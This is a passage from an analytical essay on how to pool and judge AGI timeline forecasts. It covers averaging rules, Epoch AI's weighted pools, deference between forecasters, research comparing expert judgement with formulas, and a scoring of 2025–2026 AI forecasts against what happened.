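Suppose two forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive. One has a median of 2035 and the other 2055, and each gives 80% to the eight years around their own median. If both curves are logistic, the geometric mean of their odds gives a median of 2045 and an 80% chance of AGI between 2041 and 2049, though each forecaster gave those years less than 4%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities also has a median of 2045, but it gives 40% to the eight years around each forecaster's median and less than 4% to the years from 2041 to 2049.

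The philosopher Toby Ord prefers to keep disagreement between forecasts visible. In *Broad timelines* (2026), he argues that lasting disagreement among experts should leave everyone else with a broad distribution. He thinks a mixture (the arithmetic mean of the forecasters' curves) of three 2023 forecasts, by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil, would be a reasonable choice for a reader.

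The case for the geometric mean is that each forecaster has usually weighed several models already, so forecasters should not be treated as rival models, and that a person who gives an extreme probability often has better information. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who follow the same developing story but stop watching at different times. Those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean gave better results because it gave those forecasts more weight. Another commenter imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery, where nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket a bargain.

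Tests on resolved questions favour the geometric mean by a small margin. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that it beat the arithmetic mean when combining forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, the arithmetic mean had a Brier score of 0.138 and the geometric mean 0.130. A Brier score is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the arithmetic mean's score to 0.122 and the geometric mean's to 0.116. The weighting therefore mattered more than the choice of mean, at least for questions that resolve soon enough to be checked.

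### Epoch AI's two pools

The numbers in Epoch AI's review from the early 2020s are long out of date, but the review remains a clear example of the method because the institute published every weight. Eight staff members rated how much they trusted each forecast. They rated models on how likely their assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and people or groups on how likely they were to be well calibrated on this question. Epoch AI averaged the ratings and pooled the model forecasts separately from those made by people or groups.

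| Forecast | By 2050 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | 8% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **Models pooled** | **27%** | **2089** | |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
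| Cotra's personal forecast | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **Judgements pooled** | **57%** | **2045** | |

Three of the models have not come up before. The phase transitions model treats AGI as the next jump in the growth of the world economy, after farming and industry, and estimates how many times the economy will double before that jump. The insights model starts from a guess at the share of necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and extends the pace of discovery since 1945 into the future. The last model estimates when somebody could scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer.

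Epoch AI used the arithmetic mean for the models, since each starts from different assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds for the judgements, since each is already somebody's overall view. The reasoning is sound, but the models only partly meet its conditions. The arithmetic mean requires that exactly one set of assumptions be true, yet brain emulation and machine learning could both succeed, and then the earlier date would count. Semi-informative priors are a calculation that deliberately ignores most of the evidence, not a rival theory of AI. Because the models' weights add up to 1, the average also assigns no probability to all five being wrong.

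Biological anchors supply most of the first pool's estimate for 2050. Multiplying each model's 2050 figure by its weight gives a total of about 29%, of which biological anchors contribute 23.5 points. (Epoch AI's 27% is slightly lower because it pooled smooth curves fitted to each model's figures.) The other four models have half the total weight and contribute 5.35 points, so their average is 5.35/0.5, or about 11%. Their average reaches only 24% by 2100, so removing biological anchors moves the median from 2089 to after 2100.

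The staff members disagreed most about this model, which one weighted at 0.83 and another at 0.14. The pool gives a probability of 41% by 2050 using only the first person's weights, and 16% using only the second's. Either figure would look like a calculation, since it would be a weighted average of five published models.

Epoch AI warned that its pooled results were sensitive to the weights and even more so to the averaging rule. For 2050, however, the weights matter more. With the published weights, averaging the odds of the five models gives 24% instead of 29%, a small change compared with the gap between the results from two colleagues' weights. Both rules give 57% for the judgements, so the difference between 27% and 57% does not come from using different rules. The staff's weights also barely affected the pooled judgements. Any one person's weights give between 54% and 59%, because the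 judgements were close together.

Fitting curves to forecasts can affect the combined estimate as much as averaging them does. Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave an average probability of 81% by 2100, but the review lists 89% for the same group. Averaging their odds instead of their probabilities gives 82%, so nearly all of the difference comes from the fitted curves. These were gamma distributions, which rule out AGI never arriving.

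### Counting the same opinion twice

The five judgements agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources had reached them independently. Cotra and Karnofsky, who have 29% of the weight in the second pool, both drew on Cotra's biological anchors model, which has half the weight in the first. Samotsvety's members and Metaculus users could read all of this work before making their forecasts. Averaging the two pools to get 42% therefore counts Cotra's model once directly and again through the people it influenced.

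The forecasters can't simply have copied the models, or their estimates would have been closer to 27% than to 57%. They also had other evidence, such as their experience of using the newest systems, and they had one another's opinions. A table of probabilities doesn't show how much each of these influenced their estimates.

Forecasters distinguish an independent impression from an all-things-considered estimate. According to *Independent impression*, the first is a belief formed without deferring to what other people believe, while the second allows such deference. An independent impression can still use other people's arguments, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the name in 2008, after another blogger asked for a term for what people would think if they didn't know that others disagreed.

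Suppose Ines has studied AI closely and gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035. Omar and Ruth have thought about it less, and each would say 30% if they had heard nobody else's number. Omar trusts Ines, so he gives her figure three quarters of the weight and his own a quarter, and says 52.5%. Ruth then averages their two figures with her own 30%.

| | Independent impression | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
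| Ines | 60% | 60% |
| Omar | 30% | 52.5% |
| Ruth | 30% | 47.5% |
| Average | 40% | 53.3% |

Each of them has behaved sensibly, but a reader who averages the published figures unknowingly gives Ines 78% of the weight. Omar and Ruth privately thought AGI unlikely by 2035, yet their published estimates are close to 50%. If Ines then finds an error and drops to 40%, Omar falls to 37.5% and Ruth to about 36%. The published average drops by almost 16 points, and all three appear to have changed their minds, although only Ines has.

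The researcher Sam Clarke suspected in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) that many people were treating each other's timelines as independent when all of them went back to the same ten or so people. This would make people overconfident and lead groups of friends to converge on a date for no good reason.

A survey of 91 users of two online forums, reported in *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023), gave this some support. Respondents most often named themselves and Cotra as the people they deferred to, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano came next. The survey probably understates deference, because anyone could answer and people who had formed their own views may have been keener to do so.

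Agreement between forecasting methods is weaker evidence when the forecasters share information. Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent approaches, and so consider their common shift towards earlier dates a stronger signal. But the people behind all three had seen ChatGPT, and many had read each other's work. The shift is good evidence that AI progress surprised people, but it is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

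When forecasters have separate evidence, averaging is the opposite mistake. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who both start from 10%, find unrelated evidence and move to 25%. Each piece of evidence has tripled the odds, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 3. Somebody with both pieces should triple the odds twice, to reach 50%. Averaging either the probabilities or the log odds would give 25%. The correct way to combine two forecasts therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which can't be worked out from the numbers alone.

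Some forecasters publish something close to their independent impression. A commenter on *Broad timelines* gives a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, and says that deferring to others would make this distribution somewhat wider and its median later. The commenter usually doesn't make that adjustment in published figures, to avoid starting a chain of deference. This is a good habit for anyone whose estimate others may average, though a person making a decision should use the all-things-considered estimate.

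Even an independent impression depends partly on other people's judgement. A commenter on Clarke's 2022 article pointed out that people hear technical arguments from others who chose which ones to pass on. Someone who hears only the best arguments for an early date may think they are judging the evidence when they are mostly trusting whoever selected it.

### Forecasts of different events

Averaging two probabilities makes sense only if they are for the same event. For example, the average of Halstead's 60% for Automated Coder by January 2030 and another forecaster's 20% for AGI by the same date is 40%, which is not the probability of either milestone.

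Halstead's forecast has to be converted before the two are averaged, because it is for Automated Coder rather than AGI. AI that matched top experts at virtually every cognitive task could also replace a company's programmers, so AGI in that sense should not come before Automated Coder. The chance of AGI by January 2030 is therefore the chance of Automated Coder by that date, multiplied by the chance that, if Automated Coder has arrived by then, AGI has too. If we set that second chance at 50% for illustration, Halstead's 60% becomes 30% for AGI, and the average becomes 25% instead of 40%. The conversion adds another guess, but one that readers can see. The other forecast must also share Halstead's assumption that nobody slows AI down.

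Epoch AI's second pool combines forecasts of when AI will pass an adversarial Turing test, pass the four-part Metaculus test, outperform people at every task, or become as important as the Industrial Revolution, without converting them to a common definition. Epoch AI advised readers to take the results with "an extra pinch of salt". The target was even looser in an earlier exercise, *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread*, because the forecasters had interpreted the question differently. It combined 14 people's forecasts, weighted by the votes each had received from other users, and presented the result mostly as a curiosity.

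The review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, which includes Metaculus figures from February 2026, is a more recent public attempt to combine several groups. It compares the dates by which five groups give AGI a 25% chance:

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | Unclear |
| AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | Better than people at every task |
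| Metaculus | January 2025 | 2027 | Four tests, including robotics |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | Similar tests, without robotics |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 | Adversarial Turing test |

The five dates average 2032, which is not a forecast of any particular event, even though 80,000 Hours lists a single definition for the last three groups. They also come from different years, so the average treats what superforecasters thought before ChatGPT as though they still thought it. (Metaculus alone had moved its 25% date from 2027 to 2029 by February 2026.)

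The review gives some weight to every group, but its conclusion is more careful than an average. It concludes that experts see AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility, while many expect it to take much longer. This conclusion is loose enough to remain valid despite some confusion about definitions, unlike a single date.

Estimates for different milestones can be years apart, even on the same platform. Metaculus has a separate question about "weakly general" AI, with about 1,700 forecasters and an estimate of April 2028. Its median for the harder four-part test was 2033 in February 2026. A dashboard that averaged the two would show a date in late 2030, which is not the estimate for either milestone.

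A forecast can't be converted to a common milestone if it doesn't define the event it predicts. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about whether the prediction "AGI 2027" can be scored, compares three forecasts from 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich predicts AGI in 2027 in his *State of AI Report* but doesn't define it. The AI Futures Project's April update gives Kokotajlo's date for Automated Coder as 2028. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute has a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. A reader could combine the last two forecasts by estimating how long the panel's milestone might take to follow Automated Coder. Benaich's forecast has to be left out of the average because nobody can say which event his 2027 date refers to.

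## Whether judgement or calculation forecasts better

Knowing whether judgement or calculation has been right more often would help anyone who averages a model's date for AGI with a person's decide how much weight to give each. Psychologists have compared the two methods since the 1950s, mostly in predicting how patients and students will fare, and calculation has usually done at least as well. Forecasters of AI have a much shorter record, and on most measures they underestimated progress.

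### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether judgement or calculation forecasts better. Suppose a clinic has a patient's test scores, life history and interview notes. A clinician can read the file, perhaps discuss it with colleagues, and predict how the patient will do, or someone can put the same information into a formula. Grove and Meehl call these the clinical and mechanical methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Both methods use the same information, so comparing them tests only how well each combines it.

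The few studies Meehl had to review strongly favoured formulas, and Pollock writes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* that later studies overwhelmingly agreed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6 to 16%. In the rest, roughly half, neither had much of an advantage. The clinicians' experience made no difference to these results, and they did worse relative to formulas when they had interview notes.

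A 10% advantage is modest, and *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found formulas only "somewhat" more accurate. But it is hard to find a kind of case in which experts are reliably more accurate than formulas.

The formula doesn't even have to be good. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon whose teachers rated them in 1969, some years after admission. Dawes tried to predict the ratings from an entrance test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college. In the table, a correlation of 0 means the predictions had no relation to the ratings, and 1 would be a perfect match.

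| Prediction | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's own scores | 0.19 |
| Formula with weights fitted to past students | 0.38 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.48 |

The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the students, so it is uncertain how much worse the committee did. Surprisingly, equal weights predicted better than fitted ones. In a small sample, fitted weights partly reflect chance features of that sample. Dawes reports that a formula needs 15 or 20 known cases for each input before fitting the weights is worthwhile.

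Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. In a 1972 study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded certain features of each, and then rated the overall severity. These ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival time.

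In timeline models, too, people supply the inputs and a formula combines them. But the weights in the Hodgkin's disease formula were based on 193 known survival times. The equal-weight formula for students needed no outcomes to set its weights, but its accuracy was measured by correlation, which shows only how closely predictions rise and fall with outcomes. The correlation would have been the same if the formula had placed every student a full grade too high. In an AGI forecast, an error of that kind would make the predicted date wrong.

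### Adjusting a formula's answer

Lifland and Halstead use judgement to adjust their model's output. Companies do the same with sales forecasts, which can be checked against actual sales every month. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where staff could change computer-generated figures. In three of the companies, the changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the changes reduced average error in those three by 3.6 percentage points, a small improvement given that staff adjusted about three quarters of the forecasts.

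Large adjustments improved accuracy much more than small ones, which often reduced it. Planners have to answer for a large change that goes wrong, so they usually made one only when they knew something specific that the computer's forecast didn't include, such as a coming promotion. Many small changes were reactions to random movements in a sales graph.

The direction of the adjustments also mattered. More than a third of the upward adjustments should have been downward. If the planners had kept only their downward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which came partly from the planners' colleagues in sales and marketing.

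The finding about reasons may carry over to timelines, but the finding about direction doesn't, because nobody has enough outcomes to tell which way AI forecasters lean. When Halstead set maximum lengths for the transition from Automated Coder to AGI, he had a specific omission in mind, the automation of chip production, much like the planner who knows about a promotion. Lifland makes large adjustments, of about eighteen months, mainly to allow for errors he can't identify, and the sales data include nothing comparable. Kokotajlo's shift of one month is closer to a tweak.

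At the fourth company, a retailer, the staff's upward adjustments doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff were often estimating how much stock would almost certainly be enough, whereas the computer had estimated the most likely sales. The company called both figures "forecasts". Comparing them is the same kind of mistake as comparing the most likely year for AGI with the median year.

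### Breaking an estimate into parts

Another way to bring calculation into a judgement is to split the judgement into parts. Most people have no idea how many car accidents happen in the United States each year, but they may be able to guess the number of drivers and how often a driver has an accident. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether this helps. They asked 280 people about ten quantities, randomly assigning people to guess each quantity directly or to estimate its parts and multiply them.

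They measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is how many times too high or too low a guess is. A guess of half or double the right answer has a ratio of 2. Five of the ten quantities show the range of results:

| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 24 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
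| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 17 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the estimate into parts improved accuracy for five of the six quantities in the millions or above, often greatly, but reduced it for three of the four small quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong explain that people have little sense of very large numbers, and that splitting helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The parts used to estimate the number of Argentine immigrants were not easier. The errors in the parts must also be fairly independent, because errors in the same direction compound. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

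By this standard Cotra was right to split up the computation needed to train a transformative AI, which might be 10³⁵ operations, a number nobody could guess directly. But the wait for AGI, in years, is a number of one to three digits, more like the quantities for which splitting made estimates worse. Splitting may still help if the parts are easier to estimate than the date. Coding uplift is probably easier to estimate than the date of Automated Coder, because engineers can report how much AI speeds them up today, but the time horizon that Automated Coder requires is not. Errors in the parts may also run in the same direction. Someone too impressed by AI is likely to overestimate today's uplift, underestimate the doubling time of AI's time horizon and set the required horizon too low, all of which make the forecast date earlier.

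Forecasters sometimes instead list the steps an event requires and multiply their probabilities. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* reports hardly any evidence that this works. The few controlled studies it cites mostly concern sales figures and other time series, which researchers split into trend, season and so on. Critics argue that the method reliably gives answers that are too low. Five steps at 90% each give 59%, and at 80% each they give 33%, so underestimating every step by 10 percentage points nearly halves the result.

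Listing the ways an event could happen tends to raise its estimated probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. When Tetlock divided the outcomes into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. Among the most flexible thinkers they added up to 2.09, and these people's forecasts were less accurate than before even after the probabilities were adjusted to add up to 1. A model that lists obstacles to AGI and a scenario exercise that lists routes to it can therefore push the same person's estimate in opposite directions.

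### Forecasting tournaments

The Canadian exercise was part of a study in which Tetlock, over almost twenty years, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as elections, economic growth and wars. He usually asked how likely each of three outcomes was. As Collins summarises the results, the experts did barely better than someone who assigned each outcome a probability of one third, though much better than undergraduates. A simple rule that the recent past would continue was more accurate than the experts, and statistical models were far more accurate. Experience and specialist knowledge made people more confident but not much more accurate.

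The experts had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners. In 2011 the American intelligence community began a real competition, which *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes. Five research teams forecast more than 200 events and received Brier scores. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's Good Judgment Project won. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years.

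The project's best combining formulas put 86.2% of their daily forecasts on the right side of 50%. Tetlock and colleagues attribute about a 10% advantage each to recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or markets. The combining formula gave a further 35% over a plain average. It takes the group's average odds and makes them more extreme, which is reasonable if members hold different pieces of evidence. The largest single gain therefore came from calculation applied to numbers that people had judged, which fits Dawes's view of what each is good for.

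Each year the project put its best 2% of forecasters, the original superforecasters, into elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions for two years in a row, so their success was not luck. By July 2026 some AI systems were forecasting about as well as superforecasters on a standard set of questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

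All these results depend on many similar cases with known outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered or how much a shop sold. Most tournament questions resolved between a month and a year after they were asked, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The organisers chose questions for which a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%. With known outcomes, researchers can fit a formula, compare it with a person, and tell good forecasters from lucky ones.

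No one has yet observed an outcome for AGI, so people can only score forecasts of lesser events along the way. Dawes's rule of thumb implies that fitting weights to the AI Futures Model's 33 inputs would take 500 to 660 outcomes. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts, and of independent checks on influential models, among the field's main weaknesses.

### Forecasts of AI made in 2022

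The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included many questions with near deadlines. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025, and superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. Superforecasters' proven record in other subjects therefore gave them no overall advantage. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so this result is not specific to AI.

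The tournament also allows a rare comparison of judgement and calculation by the same people. Hadshar reports superforecasters' direct estimates of when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters had separately forecast some of the inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model, so the institute could run the model with their forecasts, keeping Cotra's own estimate of the computation required.

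| Source of the estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' direct judgement | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| Cotra's model with superforecasters' inputs | 3% | 20% | 61% |
| Experts' direct judgement | 3% | 46% | 85% |

In the two rows for superforecasters, the probabilities by 2050 are much closer to each other than to the experts'. The events are not quite the same, since the model estimates when somebody could afford the training. Even so, the estimates seem to have depended less on the method than on who made them.

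Three months later the members of Samotsvety, who also had an excellent record on short-term questions, gave a 31% probability of AGI by 2030. Their definition was probably easier to meet, and ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, but neither seems enough to explain the difference between 1% and 31%. Forecasters with good records on short-term questions evidently don't all reach the same long-term forecast.

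### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In an early result, the institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would eventually pick that scenario as the closest match to events. The institute revised its wording after readers objected.

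The panel's more concrete forecasts are easier to score. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and compared the forecasts with events in October 2026. The table includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems.

| Measure | Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
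| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Most panellists | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | Most panellists | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected more progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel did, so typical forecasts were further off than the table shows. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd had also expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030. A score of 94% came after 13 months instead of at least 53, or about four times as fast.

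Forecasters did worst on mathematical research. In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because solving problems with known answers seemed a long way from having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the progress in mathematics in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". With so many forecasters, somebody was likely to be right, so Schmidt's success is little evidence of how well he would forecast AGI.

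Some forecasts held up. Todd's estimate for the 80% time horizon, six hours by the end of 2026, seemed on course in October. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, was probably too optimistic. Todd counts three formal forecasts that fell within the stated ranges and two that were much too slow. Five forecasts are too few to measure anyone's calibration, but a forecast of 32% for a score that turned out to be 94% is a large error.

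### One forecast in detail

The forecast Ajeya Cotra made in January 2026 shows how such a miss happens. The best model METR had measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, could do about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. Cotra explains on Planned Obsolescence that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the latest models seemed to be improving faster, though it wasn't clear that they were, she raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

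Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, half her median forecast, with ten months to go. She concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

METR's estimate for the best models in November was about 40 hours. Her January median was too low, but her February guess now looks too high, because at the current pace 40 hours in November would grow to only about 50 by the end of December. The February measurement was very imprecise, so some of the apparent sudden leap may have been noise, which sales planners also tend to treat as meaningful.

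Would a formula have done better? Continuing each of the three trends that METR published in January 2026 from five hours in late November 2025 gives these results a year later:

| Trend continued | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 86 hours |
| METR's estimate | | About 40 hours |

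One of the three calculations came close, and Cotra's judgement beat another. A forecaster who used the middle trend would have done better than she did, but choosing that trend is itself a judgement, and in January there was a respectable case for each of the three. Meehl could compare judgement with calculation cleanly because the formula in his clinical cases was fixed before anyone saw the patient. That isn't possible here, since the forecaster has to choose the formula each time.

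### How AI 2027 has done

Lifland and colleagues compared the *AI 2027* scenario with events in August 2026 and found that progress had been about 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted, so twelve months of predicted progress took about 13 to 17 months. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It underestimated revenue, though, putting the largest AI company's at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

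The grade deserves some caution, because the people who wrote the scenario also graded it, and measuring the overall pace of AI progress involves choices about what to count. On the other hand, their median forecasts were somewhat later than the scenario's dates, so they had thought it more likely than not that progress would be slower than in the scenario.

The scenario's success so far is also no reason to trust the timelines simulation released with it, because that success is due at least partly to the authors' judgement. Later corrections moved the simulation's median by 27 months.

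### One surprise or many

Forecasters with very different methods made much the same mistake. Todd and Cotra were both unsure whether AI's faster recent progress would last, and they set their forecasts below what the faster trend implied. Calculation did not prevent the mistake either, since one growth rate set too low had earlier led Cotra's biological anchors model to a date that now looks decades too late.

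Expecting an unusual run to fade is normally sensible. Fildes and Goodwin criticise planners who ignored older data because "back then the trends were different", and who sometimes gave their software only six months of sales. In AI, people who ignored older data did better, at least if they didn't trust the very fastest estimate. Two findings from the tournaments fit this outcome more closely. Tetlock's experts lost to the rule that the recent past continues, and Tetlock and colleagues report that forecasters more often react too little to news than too much. Superforecasters may also have learned their caution on political questions with deadlines a few months away, where the best guess is often that little will change. That habit would have led them to underestimate a quantity that doubles every four months.

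Todd names another mistake, which a little arithmetic would have prevented. When a score grows by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points sees the rise from 2% to 4% and expects a score of 10% to reach only about 12% in the same time. Todd reports making better forecasts after correcting for this and for the faster trend at the end of 2025.

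The six misses look like stronger evidence than they are. Forecasts were too low for two benchmarks, time horizon, AI's share of work, revenue and mathematical research. If these were unrelated questions, each as likely to turn out above the forecast as below it, the chance of all six landing above would be 1 in 64. But they are closely related, because better training methods raise benchmark scores and lengthen the time horizon, which brings in customers. If one common cause decided all six, the chance of them all landing above would be one in two. The misses are therefore good evidence that AI progressed faster than expected from 2025 to 2026, but weak evidence that these forecasts are always too low.

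The scored forecasts also do not justify multiplying every AGI forecast by a correction factor, because they concern intermediate measures over about 18 months. A FrontierMath score can reach 94% more than three years earlier than forecast while AGI stays as far away as a sceptic thought, if what remains is the untidy work that benchmarks leave out. This record is consistent with expecting both high scores and a long wait.

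### The optimists

People who run AI companies erred in the other direction, but in Todd's assessment they were only slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, a reader would have done well to expect it in six to eighteen. That is a smaller error than the superforecasters', but it still allows for waits up to three times as long as promised. If the same proportion held for longer forecasts, AGI promised in two years could take six. Nobody knows whether it holds, because most of the dates in company leaders' longer forecasts have not yet arrived.

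It is impossible to tell from the leaders' record over 18 months how much inside knowledge helped them or how much an interest in sounding confident misled them. Knowing about the next model also helps less with longer-range forecasts. Not every optimistic forecast that failed counts heavily against its author. In the January 2025 forecasts that 80,000 Hours collected, company leaders gave AGI a 25% chance by 2026. Cotra gave full automation of AI research a 10% chance by the end of 2026, and she mentions on Planned Obsolescence that others in the field thought this was a bit high. Neither has happened as of early December, but events with chances of 10% and 25% usually don't happen.

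The arrival of Automated Coder is the first outcome that could show which of the better-known timelines is more accurate. In their August 2026 forecasts, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would not have arrived by April 2030, and Lifland gave a little under 50%. If it has not arrived by then and nobody has slowed AI down, the outcome will favour Lifland's forecast over Kokotajlo's by almost five to one. Because both men used the same model, this would show whose inputs and adjustments were better, but not whether either should have used a model at all.

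## When a guess is presented as a calculation

Until events show which timelines were right, readers have to judge a forecast partly by how its author made it, and they can do that only if the author describes the method accurately. An author who presents a guess as a calculation may say nothing false about AI and still lead readers to think they have learned more than they have.

### Four kinds of published number

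Some forecasters say openly that their estimates are guesses. In an interview, Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 as his own opinion. He may turn out to be wrong, but listeners had no reason to think he had calculated the figure.

Others openly put guessed inputs into a real formula. Thomas Kwa's model of the automation of AI research gave a date in 2032, and Kwa called its eight inputs educated guesses. Readers are misled only when somebody repeats the date without that warning, which is easy to do because the title of Kwa's article includes the date but not the warning.

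A forecaster can also choose a model's inputs to fit an answer already held. Suppose someone is convinced that Automated Coder will arrive in January 2030. With Kokotajlo's inputs the simple uplift formula gives May 2028, so this forecaster tries other inputs until the date comes out right. A colleague who is convinced of September 2027 does the same:

| Date wanted | Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at milestone | Wait from August 2026 |
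|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 3 | 4 months | 20 | 13 months |
| January 2030 | 1.5 | 7 months | 30 | 41 months |

Both dates were chosen before the inputs, so the calculation is no evidence for either of them. This is hard to spot, because none of the inputs would look strange on its own and anyone can rerun the formula and get the same dates. People seldom tune a model this deliberately. More often they move some inputs towards their existing beliefs without meaning to, as Lifland conceded he had probably done in April 2025. Working backwards from a date is honest if the forecaster admits it, and it is useful to know that someone who expects January 2030 should be comfortable with a doubling time of about seven months.

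Finally, a person can report a calculation they never did. Suppose a client asks a consultant how likely AGI is by 2032. The consultant thinks for a minute, settles on a bit more than a third, and writes, "Our analysis of computing and benchmark trends gives a probability of 37%." A language model can write such a sentence just as easily.

The consultant misleads the client about whether any analysis exists, and the client can find out by asking to see it. Asking to see the tuned model wouldn't reveal that the forecaster chose the inputs to fit the date, because the calculation exists and its arithmetic is correct. To tell whether this happened, a reader would have to know what the forecaster believed beforehand, or have proof that the forecaster fixed the inputs before seeing any result.

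### Do calculations impress readers?

The case that this does harm has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Readers trust a number more if it looks calculated.
2. Many timeline numbers that look calculated depend mostly on judgement.
3. Readers therefore trust those numbers more than the evidence warrants.

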